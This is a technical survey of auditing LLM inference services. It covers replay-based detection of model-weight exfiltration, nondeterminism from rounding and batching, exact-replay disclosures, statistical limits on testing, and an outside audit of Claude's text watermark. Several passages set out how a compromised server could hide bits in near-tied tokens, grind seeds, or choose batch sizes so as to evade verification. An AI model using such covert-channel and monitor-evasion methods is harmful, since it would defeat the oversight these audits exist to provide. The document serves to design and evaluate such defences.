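The tolerance for rounding lets an attacker hide some information in the output. If two tokens are nearly tied, an uncompromised server could return either, so a compromised one can use the choice to send a bit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information an attacker who controls an inference server could send this way when smuggling out the model's weights inside ordinary replies.

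For every token in the vocabulary, their verifier estimates the probability that an honest machine with this seed could have returned it, given normal rounding. Suppose rounding changes the gap between two totals with a standard deviation of 0.1. The token with a margin of 0.3 is then three standard deviations away and has a probability of about 0.1%, while the one with a margin of 2.5 is practically impossible. The verifier accepts tokens above some minimum probability. If it would accept n tokens at a position, the attacker can send at most log₂ n bits there. For example, if 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit averages 0.02 bits per token.

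The real detector also checks a token's rank. It labels a token "dangerous" only if its probability is too low and its logit is outside the model's top few. An improbable token within the top few is labelled "suspicious" instead. With a cut-off at rank 8, the attacker can choose among at most eight suspicious tokens, which can encode at most three bits.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, so an attacker would need over 200 times as long to steal a model. If a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. This estimate assumes ordinary prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found that an attacker who also picks prompts that make the output less predictable can reduce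 the slowdown to a factor of between 60 and 118.

A limit like this protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 0.5% of 17 bits per token, a 128-bit encryption key would fit into about 1,500 tokens, or three long answers. That is a worst case, because Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker's accomplice knows the model's exact probabilities. Still, a 200-fold slowdown offers little reassurance to an auditor worried about a leaked password. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) makes the same objection to all statistical checks of this kind, which can reduce the capacity of the hidden channel but not eliminate it.

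### False alarms over months of traffic

Rinberg and colleagues give the false positive rate as 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract, but as 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%, in the introduction. The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. If false alarms are independent, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one at a rate of 0.01%, and more than 99% would at a rate of 1%.

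Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured honest traffic on four models. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed from the replay, but 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one difference. They then tried raising an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. Over the course of 250 responses, this rule flagged nearly every honest stream of traffic. It also completely missed one type of attack, because the attacker's tokens all ranked near the top and so counted only as "suspicious". Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so these results show a failure of the simplest way to use their scores.

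Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose an alternative that works like a running bet against the provider's honesty. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and picks an event, such as "the response contains a mismatch with a margin above 0.5". Suppose calibration shows that at most 10% of honest responses trigger it. The auditor could multiply the stake by 2.8 when the event occurs and by 0.8 when it doesn't. For an honest provider, the stake doesn't grow on average, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If an attack raises the rate to 50%, the stake typically passes 200 after about 13 responses.

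A theorem by Jean Ville guarantees that, if the provider is honest, a bet of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the auditor watches. Allowing another 0.5% for calibration errors gives a lifetime false alarm rate of at most 1%. The real method runs seven such bets with different margins and averages them. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software stay similar to those used for calibration.

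How well the method detects an attack depends on whether the attacker knows the seed. Without the seed, an attacker can't tell which tokens will be near-ties once the noise is added, so their changes cause mismatches with wide margins. The method detected all of these streams, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, with no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can change only near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the method detected this attacker at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest mismatches have wider margins, it didn't detect the attacker within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token.

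### What the auditor must have

Replay requires the model's weights, so an outsider can use it on open models but not on a proprietary service. A developer can also use replay to check its own servers.

The auditor also needs the exact sampling code. Instead of using Gumbel-Max, some engines draw one random number between 0 and 1, line up the tokens' probabilities end to end and return the token whose interval contains the number. Rinberg and colleagues note that some software, such as Ollama, skips the random draw when top-p filtering leaves only one token. An auditor's program that draws a number anyway will use the wrong random numbers from then on. Neither team tested speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Replaying it requires a record of what happened to each proposal.

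Including a seed in a request can change which code runs. According to *Break Step* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, vLLM gives each request that has a seed its own random number generator and samples the others together in one batch. If only the auditor's requests have seeds, a provider could recognise them and process only those honestly. To prevent this, the service has to assign and record a seed for every request. The operator of *EigenAI* (2026), a system for reproducible inference, does this by putting the seed and sampling settings in a receipt. The seeds should also differ between requests, because two vLLM requests with the same seed get the same random numbers at each step.

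The log must be trustworthy, because a provider that writes its own could send the user one answer and log another. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume a tamper-evident log of every prompt, output and seed, and a random choice of entries to replay that the provider can neither predict nor influence. With such a log, the auditor can check real traffic instead of sending test prompts that the provider might recognise. If 1% of messages are altered, a random sample of about 460 entries has a 99% chance of including at least one altered message.

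The provider also mustn't be free to choose the seed. In the three-token example, a provider can get the third token by trying seeds until one selects it, which takes about 11 attempts on average. It then reports that seed, and the replay matches perfectly. Sending ten hidden bits in a reply this way takes about 1,000 attempts, and no comparison of tokens would reveal them. Rinberg and colleagues want a trusted generator to produce the seed, tie it to the request and limit retries. In their strictest design, a separate trusted system releases the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one, so the server can't search ahead for convenient choices.

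The two papers share several authors but disagree about whether users should be able to set seeds. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to allow this so that customers can check the service. Rinberg and colleagues advise against it because a thief outside the company could use the seed to coordinate with a compromised server. Each recommendation suits the threat its paper considers. An auditor who distrusts both the provider and its customers would need a seed that neither of them chooses.

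## Deciding which differences are honest

An auditor who replays a response has to decide in advance how large a mismatch an honest provider could produce. If the auditor sets this limit too low, they will accuse honest providers, but if they set it too high, changes made by a subverted implementation can stay below the limit and go undetected.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers store a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In mathematical terms, floating-point addition is not associative. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20. Adding the first two gives 10^20, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, and subtracting 10^20 then gives 0. Cancelling the two large numbers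 first leaves 0.1.

A forward pass adds up long lists of products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each list among many small cores and then combines their subtotals. A kernel is the program that carries out one such operation on the GPU. Inference software usually has several kernels for the same operation and picks one to suit the size of the job, so changing the job's size can change the order of addition and slightly alter the logits.

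The size of the job depends on the batch, which is the group of requests the server processes together. Outputs vary mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies", according to a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Many engineers used to attribute the variation to cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Karvonen and colleagues cite the post's best-known result, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different outputs.

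Rounding rarely changes any particular token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated them under a varying load. The two versions of a reply typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs had little in common after the first mismatch.

Other honest choices also change the arithmetic:

- **Chip design.** Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran one prompt on seven Nvidia products for *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. The H100 and H200 agreed in every bit, as did two versions of the A100, but the A100 and H100 results differed.
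- **Parallelism.** Splitting each layer across several chips changes the order of addition. Giving each chip whole layers does not, and Cankaya got identical results from one, two and four A100s arranged this way.
- **Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can take from a batch, so other customers' requests can affect which experts process a token. This changes the calculation itself as well as its rounding.

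The choice of inference engine can matter more than any of these. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with Hugging Face's Transformers library, using the same weights, prompts and chip at temperature zero. On a set of maths problems, one model's score varied by 16.6 percentage points across the engines. Most of that gap came from hidden defaults. The lowest-scoring engine, Ollama, penalised repeated words and added an extra token to the start of the prompt. Just turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points. These defaults would violate a specification that fixed the prompt and settings, even though nobody meant any harm. After the researchers aligned the defaults, numerical differences still moved some scores by several points in either direction.

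### The null hypothesis as a set

Honest implementations differ, so the auditor needs a composite null hypothesis, one that covers a set C of acceptable implementations. The hypothesis is that the deployed system's output distribution matches that of some member of C. To keep the false positive rate at or below 5% for every member, the auditor calculates the threshold each one needs and uses the highest.

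Suppose an auditor counts unusual replies in a sample of 200. One honest set-up gives an unusual reply 0.5% of the time, another 2%, and a subverted service 3%.

| The auditor flags a service with | First honest set-up flagged | Second honest set-up flagged | Subverted service flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 unusual replies | 2% | 57% | 85% |
| More than 7 unusual replies | below 0.1% | 5% | 25% |

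If only the first set-up is acceptable, the auditor can use the lower threshold, and the test has 85% power. If the second is also acceptable, the auditor must use the higher threshold, and power falls to 25%. A large enough sample would separate 3% from 2%, but if the subverted service kept its rate at 2%, this test could never distinguish it from the second honest set-up.

### An honest implementation left out

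Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of Token-DiFR's main honest pool because the mismatches were as large as those from an 8-bit cache. Those runs used the specified weights and precision, with added code that copied vLLM's sampling procedure, so any mismatch came from the forward pass. The researchers wrote that users must ultimately decide whether such differences are acceptable.

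Pape and colleagues made the opposite choice, using Hugging Face's library as the reference and measuring how much vLLM and the other engines differed from it. Both choices are reasonable, because a specification that gives only the weights, precision and sampling settings doesn't establish which engine is right. An auditor can fairly exclude an engine if the specification ruled it out before the test. Excluding an engine afterwards because it makes the test less sensitive would penalise a provider for a gap in the specification.

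Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler way to set the limit. The auditor makes a small change to one reference implementation, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and treats any mismatch up to the size this change causes as benign. This avoids collecting runs from every permitted set-up and makes the tolerance explicit, but the auditor must also accept any subversion whose effect on the score is equally small.

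### Undocumented settings

An outsider testing a commercial service has to accept a wider set of differences as honest, because providers often don't document their temperature, top-p and top-k cutoffs, repetition penalties or system prompts. *API-TAIL* treats differences caused by any of these as legitimate and looks only for replies that came from another model.

The auditor runs the advertised model over each reply and adds up −ln p over the reply's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. The auditor then subtracts the total expected at a given temperature and divides by the standard deviation. If the expected total is 100 and the standard deviation is 12, a reply with a total of 142 scores 3.5.

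Next, the auditor finds the temperature that brings the sum of the replies' scores closest to zero. An undocumented setting tends to shift every score in the same direction, so this adjustment removes most of its effect. Replies from a substitute model remain as outliers. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

The researchers simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations and set the threshold at the highest limit any of them required. With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary commercial endpoints. The test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 3.5% of audits with short replies, but this rose to 26.9% when the researchers removed the five configurations with repetition or presence penalties. An earlier study by the same team had found that this endpoint applies a presence penalty, which discourages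 words that have already appeared.

The wide set makes detection much harder for other methods. The researchers recalibrated two two-sample tests, the MMD test and the rank-based test, on the same configurations. With 200 short replies, neither had any power to detect a service that sent 10% of requests to a closely related model. API-TAIL detected this 33% of the time for the Qwen model and 89% of the time for the Gemma model. But on longer replies, it caught one deployment of the previous Qwen release at most 7% of the time, even when that model answered a quarter of the requests. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also passed on short replies.

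The set of configurations suits a customer who wants to know which model is answering, but it is too broad for an auditor of inference code, because a changed temperature or a hidden system prompt could itself be the subversion. The test flagged one endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones, but it isn't designed to find such changes reliably.

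### Making honest runs agree

A provider can narrow the set of honest differences by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines published such kernels in 2025, and vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference engines, soon added modes based on the idea.

Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for the original batch-invariant kernels, but Gond and colleagues measured larger losses. In matrix multiplication, the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for Nvidia's standard library. In SGLang, 11 simultaneous requests produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of them required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415.

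Some of this loss came from kernels that didn't use the chip's newest features. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model and calls the overhead in generating text "negligible". For attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier ones, DeepSeek wrote two kernels. One handles a sequence on a single processing unit of the GPU, and the other spreads it over several units to save time, but both add numbers in the same order. The company also replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own, and reports that this is as fast as the usual methods in most major cases. Batch invariance therefore need not slow a model much, but DeepSeek had to write specialised kernels to achieve this. Gond and colleagues object that providers would have to repeat this work for different models and chips.

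The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then rechecks them in fixed-size windows. It discards any token that fails the check and resumes from the last good one. More than half of requests need no correction, and the extra work applies only to requests for deterministic output. That restriction is a weakness for an audit, because requesting determinism can reveal the auditor, just as requesting a seed can.

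Batch size is also only one of the things that vary on a server. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call inference on a fixed deployment deterministic if the same prompt and sampler state always give bit-for-bit identical logits, however the server batches requests, divides up prompts or reuses stored results. They found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all their tests on Llama 3.1 8B but not on Gemma 3 4B. Exact replay requires that generating a reply token by token match processing the finished text in one pass, but with one choice of attention software, only 5 of 384 comparisons between the two matched.

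Vosti, the engine Qin and colleagues built, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Qin and colleagues also used software to prove that Vosti meets their definition, assuming that components such as the compiler work correctly. It runs on a single GPU, doesn't support mixture-of-experts models and is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. Getting identical results across different kinds of chip slows computation more. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained with operations that give identical bits on ordinary processors and on Nvidia and Apple GPUs, but its matrix multiplications ran several times slower than a standard baseline.

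### Recording the conditions instead

Cankaya leaves the serving software unchanged and records the conditions that determine the order of addition. Repeated runs in vLLM and Hugging Face's library gave identical bits when these conditions stayed fixed:

- the chip model
- the software versions, including the attention software
- the number format of the weights and the kernel that reads them
- the number of chips sharing each layer
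- the batch size

Different physical cards of the same model also agreed, and the tests included mixture-of-experts models with about 120,000 tokens of context.

Most of these conditions rarely change, but the batch size can change at every step, so the provider has to log one extra integer per forward pass. If a pass mixes prompts with replies in progress, the provider must also log each request's length and type. The text of the other requests never affected the result in Cankaya's tests, but it could in a model whose experts have capacity limits. The auditor would then need to replay the whole batch.

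Cankaya found one exception, atomic addition, in which many groups of GPU threads add their subtotals to the same memory location in whatever order they arrive. That order varies from run to run and can't be reproduced from a log of the settings. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model tested that gave varying results for this reason, and Cankaya traced the problem to the kernel that unpacks its 4-bit weights. One 4-bit format of Qwen3 8B gave identical results with a kernel called Marlin, but the results varied when Cankaya switched Marlin off and vLLM fell back on a kernel that uses atomic addition.

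There may be more exceptions. Pape and colleagues found that the LMDeploy engine's choice between tokens with exactly equal logits depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya's comparison of log-probabilities and internal values wouldn't reveal a fault in token selection. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input matched in only 16 of 20 cases, and the researchers hadn't identified the kernel responsible. A provider should therefore test its own set-up before promising exact replay.

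### Replaying without the same chip

An auditor whose chips differ from the provider's would normally have to tolerate the output differences the chips cause. Cankaya compared the A100 and H100 to see which other changes this tolerance would hide. Changing the attention software produced differences 5 to 10 times as large as those between the chips, so the auditor could still detect it. A false batch size produced differences no larger than those between the chips, so the auditor would miss it.

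To remove this tolerance, Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor. The A100's matrix circuits take eight products and a running total, line them up with the largest, cut off any bits outside a 26-bit window and add what is left. The program follows the same steps. For functions such as exponentials, which Nvidia's chips approximate, it uses tables of answers recorded from real chips. It also copies each kernel's order of addition, using a catalogue of which kernel Nvidia's library selects for each matrix size.

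Cankaya compared the emulator with real chips running Qwen3-4B, a small model:

| Part of the model | Chips | Values that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block (half of one layer) | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | None with Nvidia's CUTLASS kernels |
| Attention block (the other half), 4,000 tokens | A100 | None of 71 million |
| Complete forward pass through all 36 layers, 32 and 250 tokens | A100 | None |
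| One matrix multiplication in the feed-forward block, 100 tokens | H100 with Nvidia's standard library | 37.9% |

The H100 failure came from a family of proprietary kernels that Nvidia's library sometimes selects for short inputs. These kernels are deterministic, so an auditor with a real H100 could still replay them. Cankaya has not emulated a mixture-of-experts model, but argues from the source code that doing so would require no new kinds of arithmetic. The complete emulation is strong evidence that the rounding is predictable, but it covers only one small model on one type of chip.

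Emulation is slow, so the auditor would check only a random sample. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and a daily sample of 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens. Checking that sample would keep about three server processors busy, or at least 30 after allowing for emulation's slowdown. If 0.1% of records are false, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one. That figure assumes 3,200 independent draws, but the processor estimate groups the requests into 50 batches of 64. If a provider falsified whole batches, the auditor would have only 50 independent draws, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

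### How much of the noise objection survives

If a provider avoids atomic additions, keeps its software fixed and keeps complete records, each logged request has one correct set of logits. Any mismatch then needs an explanation, and rounding is a weak one. Karvonen and colleagues expected statistical checks to remain necessary where providers use varied chips and custom kernels. Those checks are still necessary for an outsider who doesn't know which chips and kernels handled a request. But if the log identifies them, the auditor can compare the response with output from that exact configuration instead of a range pooled across configurations.

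Exact replay still leaves a subverted server some choices to exploit. When two tokens are nearly tied, the server could pick a batch size whose rounding produces the token the attacker prefers. The replay would match because the server did use that batch size. Batch-invariant kernels would prevent this, but Cankaya points out that they also make the batch size impossible to check from the outputs. A provider could then run unreported requests in the same batch. An auditor should prefer batch-invariant kernels if the concern is altered replies, but may want kernels whose results reveal the batch size if the concern is hidden computation.

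A perfect match also doesn't show that the code is correct. Qin and colleagues give the example of an engine that always returns zeros, which is deterministic but useless. If the reference contains a bug, an exact replay can reproduce the bug and pass.

To make exact replay possible, a provider would have to disclose all of the following:

| Disclosure | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Weights in the exact number format served | The numbers in the calculation |
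| Chip model, and how chips share the work when reading prompts and when generating replies | Rounding in the circuits and between chips |
| Versions of the engine and libraries, and any custom kernels | The order of addition in software |
| Batch size at each step, with lengths and types for mixed batches | Which kernel ran |
| Full prompt after the provider's template and system prompt | The tokens the model received |
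| Sampling code, seed, temperature, cutoffs and penalties | Which token the logits produced |

The auditor also has to keep old software versions to replay old responses. In Cankaya's tests on the A100, moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of Nvidia's CUDA software changed nothing, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%. Storing versions and batch sizes is easy. For a proprietary model, the weights are the hardest item to obtain.

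## When the auditor cannot run the honest implementation

Nearly all the tests so far compare the deployed service with a reference the auditor can sample or replay. For a large proprietary model, only the developer can run that reference, so the auditor has to use a substitute and make an extra assumption about what honest output looks like.

### Why a cipher is easier to check

Anyone can read the standard for a published cipher, write a program that follows it and run the program on a laptop.

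An open-weight language model takes more effort. The auditor can download the weights, but a model with a trillion of them, at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, or at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Companies can also serve the same weights differently. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B at temperature zero on 100 prompts, and the replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. Still, an auditor who has the weights can usually build a reference good enough for a statistical test.

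The auditor of a proprietary model has neither the weights nor the serving code. The code is largely undocumented and changes often, so even a complete copy provided during an audit would soon be outdated. The null hypothesis is still well defined, but the auditor has no independent way to sample from the specified output distribution. Cai and colleagues conclude that checking log-probabilities against a reference cannot work for proprietary models.

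Tests for dishonest resellers avoid this problem by using the developer's own service as the trusted reference. An auditor cannot do this when auditing the developer.

### Comparing a provider with itself

An auditor might compare two services run by the same developer, such as its chat application and its API. This tests whether the services are consistent with each other, but not whether either runs the honest implementation.

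Suppose the developer makes the same alteration to both services, such as the earlier one that changed the shares of answers A, B and C. Each service is then at a distance of 0.10 from the reference, but the distance between them is zero. A two-sample test with a 5% false positive rate will therefore flag the pair only 5% of the time, no matter how many samples the auditor collects.

If the services differ, the auditor can't tell which one is honest, and both may be. In November 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed Claude Opus 4.7 as carrying a text watermark on Anthropic's own services, while the rollout on Amazon's cloud was due to finish by 10 November. Until then, the same model could have had different samplers on the two services for a publicly announced reason.

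Comparing hosts run by independent companies is more informative. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) measure how far each host of an open model is from the pooled outputs of all the others, then divide by the median host's distance. This ratio can single out one deviant host, but it can't reveal a change that all of them share. For a proprietary model, every host gets the weights from the same developer, so a shared change is the main concern.

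### When no test can have power

Let X be the complete record of an audit, including every prompt and reply. A test assigns each possible record x a probability φ(x) of flagging the service. Let C be the set of record distributions that an acceptable implementation could produce, given everything the auditor knows. A test with a false positive rate of at most α must satisfy

E_P[φ(X)] ≤ α for every distribution P in C

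where E_P is the average when records come from P. Now suppose a subverted implementation produces records with distribution Q. The test's power is E_Q[φ(X)]. If Q is also in C, the inequality applies to Q, so the power is at most α.

The proof holds for any number of samples and any amount of computing power. It also covers an auditor who picks each prompt after reading the earlier replies, provided the acceptable implementation would respond in the same way throughout. If Q is not in C but is within total variation distance η of some member of C, the power is at most α + η. This distance is between complete records, so it can grow as the auditor collects more replies.

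Statisticians know this limit from other subjects. *On Nonparametric Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2015) proves it for the case where acceptable distributions come arbitrarily close to every alternative. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) credits a similar result to Romano (2004).

Missing information enlarges C. Suppose, for example, that an honest model's logit for "yes" is 1 higher than its logit for "no". It answers "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. If the provider may use any temperature in that range without disclosing it, the auditor must accept any share of "yes" answers from 73% to 88%. A subverted service that says "yes" 80% of the time looks like an honest one at temperature 0.72, so the auditor would have no grounds to flag it even with a perfect measurement.

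Asking more questions helps if the auditor knows the logits, because all the answers must then be consistent with a single temperature. Without the weights, the auditor doesn't know the logits, and almost any set of answers could come from some honest model. The exceptions are outputs that the specification rules out, such as malformed tool calls, which the auditor can recognise without a reference.

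According to *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), when a testing problem is this hard, the only way to gain power against even one alternative is to restrict the null hypothesis. An AI auditor would therefore have to rule out some of the distributions in C, based on either further disclosure from the provider or further assumptions.

The limit still applies when a test succeeds in a demonstration. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) distinguishes guaranteed power from "apparent power", which a test has only when the data happen to be favourable. A test may catch every altered model in a laboratory because nobody designed those models to resemble an acceptable one.

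A distance between the honest and altered distributions isn't always enough either. *A Power Analysis* gives an example in which the honest distribution is flat between 0 and 1, and each alternative adds a wave, so its density is 1 + sin(2πnx) for some whole number n. All the alternatives are equally far from the flat distribution. An auditor who knows n can look for that wave, but any test with a fixed number of samples will flag some finer waves hardly more often than it flags the flat distribution. A secret key creates a similar difficulty, because it picks one pattern from a huge number of possibilities.

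### A known change to Claude's sampler

In 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders an unusual chance to try such an audit. On 2 August, the EU AI Act began requiring providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that new Claude models comply by changing where the sampler gets its randomness. A secret key and the last few words, instead of an arbitrary random number, determine which of several plausible words comes next. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text fits the resulting pattern.

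The watermark is lawful and publicly announced, so it isn't subversion, but it presents outsiders with the same technical problem as a subverted sampler would. The inference code contains a keyed change with undisclosed settings, and outsiders have no unmarked copy of the model for comparison. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that users cannot switch the watermark off, and argues that without independent verification it is rational for them to assume the worst.

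Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The software combines each key with the preceding tokens and a candidate word to compute a 0 or a 1. With one key, it draws two candidates from the model's distribution and keeps the one with a 1, breaking ties at random. If four fruits are equally likely and two of them have a 1 in this context, both candidates have a 0 only a quarter of the time. The two fruits with a 1 are therefore chosen 37.5% of the time each, and the other two 12.5% each. More keys add more rounds, which strengthens the preference.

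Different contexts favour different fruits, so the preferences cancel out over varied text. They don't cancel if someone repeatedly uses the same context, so an outsider without the key might be able to detect them. The undetectable watermarks defined earlier would leave no such trace.

### Ten attempts that found nothing

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) audited the watermark through Anthropic's ordinary API, starting in September, with a test that Gloaguen and colleagues published in 2025. Each prompt has the model complete a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. Ten sentence openings and nine digits give 90 combinations. If there is a watermark, the model should favour the same fruits after the same digits, whatever the opening. The score is near 0 if there is no such agreement and 10 if agreement is complete.

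A local copy of Qwen2.5-3B scored 10 with the standard SynthID code and 1 without the watermark. Resampling these results showed that three replies per combination would have been enough to detect the watermark in all 30 trials.

Desyatirikov then tried ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked, collecting roughly five to thirteen replies per combination. The configurations differed in the length and form of the context, the fruits, the way of submitting requests and the text before the answer. None produced a significant result. Nine scored 2 or less, and the tenth was uninformative because Fable answered "pears" in 612 of 628 replies.

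One possible explanation is the way the code handles repeated contexts. To limit its effect on the text, SynthID marks each context only once and samples normally when the context recurs. The standard code ignores the prompt when it checks for repeats, but Desyatirikov made a version that includes it. The published test puts the digits in the prompt and asks the model to copy them, so this version treats the copied digits as a repeat and leaves the next word unmarked. The score fell to 1, the same as without a watermark, although the watermark was still active elsewhere. More samples can't reveal it, because the marked and unmarked models have the same distribution at the one position the test measures.

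Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's code works this way. The experiment shows only that the test can fail to reject even when a watermark is active. Another possibility is that Claude's watermark is weak. On the local model, the test detected a one-key watermark in only 13% of trials with 1,000 replies per combination, but it detected a two-key watermark in every trial with ten replies per combination.

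### What the sibling models revealed

Desyatirikov redesigned the prompts to make the model write digits that were not already in the prompt. One version described the number, for instance as twelve copies of the digit 3. This version detected both forms of the watermark on the local model, but it also flagged the model when there was no watermark, because naming a digit changed which fruit the model preferred.

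Another version of the test asked for two lines, with either the same number on both or different numbers. If the context repeats, the second fruit should be unmarked, so the two kinds of request should give different results. This worked on the local models. On Claude, the test flagged both Fable and the older Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked. The request itself had changed the answers before any context could repeat. Fable chose bananas on the first line 42% of the time when the numbers were the same and 13% when they differed. Without an unmarked model from the same family, the auditor might have reported this difference as the watermark.

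In the final design, the model had to rewrite a forty-digit number without the spaces between its digits. Only the last digit varied. Before collecting the main data, Desyatirikov wrote down what would count as detection: a p-value below 0.01 on Fable, no significant result on Haiku, enough variety in the answers, and refusals that didn't depend on the last digit.

The effect on Fable was large. Its share of "kiwis" was 68% and 72% when the last digit was 1 or 2, but 20%, 19% and 24% when it was 3, 5 or 6. After adjusting for each opening's usual share, the gap between the highest and lowest averages was 0.57, versus 0.07 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5, another model not yet marked. The main analysis gave a p-value of 0.0005, but a different estimate of the noise gave 0.055.

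The planned decision was still "inconclusive". Fable's safety classifier refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round the number of refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. A filter that removes some kinds of replies more often after certain digits can create a pattern by itself. The pattern remained in combinations with few refusals, but Desyatirikov had not planned that check and did not use it to change the verdict.

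In a later check with the same forty-digit prompts, an unwatermarked Qwen3-8B run locally showed a shift of 0.59, slightly larger than Fable's. The size of the shift is therefore weak evidence of a watermark.

### The same model before and after

By November, Anthropic's support table listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as watermarked too. On 8 November, Desyatirikov repeated the test on both and on two newer models. None of the models refused a request.

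| Model and month | Listed as watermarked | Shift | Correlation with Fable's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | Yes | 0.57 | – |
| Sonnet 5, September | No | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5, November | Yes | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5, September | No | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5, November | Yes | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5, November | Yes | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5, November | Yes | 0.39 | 0.89 |

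The change in Sonnet 5 is the strongest evidence in the audit. A natural bias toward certain digits would not suddenly appear in the same model, and refusals can't explain the pattern because that test had no refusals. Models that share a watermark key and split the number into the same tokens should also choose the same fruits more often after the same digits, as four of these models did.

Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. Sonnet 5's main p-value was 0.016, which the new plan also classed as inconclusive. The comparison relies on Anthropic's table, which doesn't show when marking began or whether anything else about the service changed. Despite these doubts, Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift but leaves the original verdict unchanged.

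A detector with the key could confirm that the text is watermarked. Anthropic offers one only in a private preview for eligible organisations, and Desyatirikov did not have access. Even a positive result would not prove that the watermark caused the measured shift.

This audit used only one of several published tests, so a better-funded attempt might succeed. But Desyatirikov had advantages that someone looking for subversion would lack. The provider had announced the change, researchers had published the basic algorithm, and unmarked related models were available for comparison.

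### Four substitutes for the reference

The audit used several stand-ins for the missing reference. Each assumes something about the honest implementation, which makes C in the proof smaller.

| Substitute | What the auditor assumes | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| Samples stored during the audit | The audited service was honest, and no permitted update has changed its outputs | Subversion already present during the audit, and changes on other prompts |
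| Tracking one endpoint over time | The service was honest when tracking began | Subversion present from the start, and changes on untracked prompts |
| Sibling models | The sibling has the same natural habits but not the alteration | An alteration made to the whole family |
| Surrogate models | A test that works on the surrogate will work on the deployed model | Alterations that the auditor didn't think to build |

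### Samples stored during the audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, consider a regulator who certifies a model and afterwards has only API access. The regulator scores replies for some behaviour, such as toxicity, and compares the certified version's scores with the current version's on the same prompts. The test is a running bet like the one used for detecting stolen weights, with a small neural network choosing the bets. After each prompt, the stake changes by the factor

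(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

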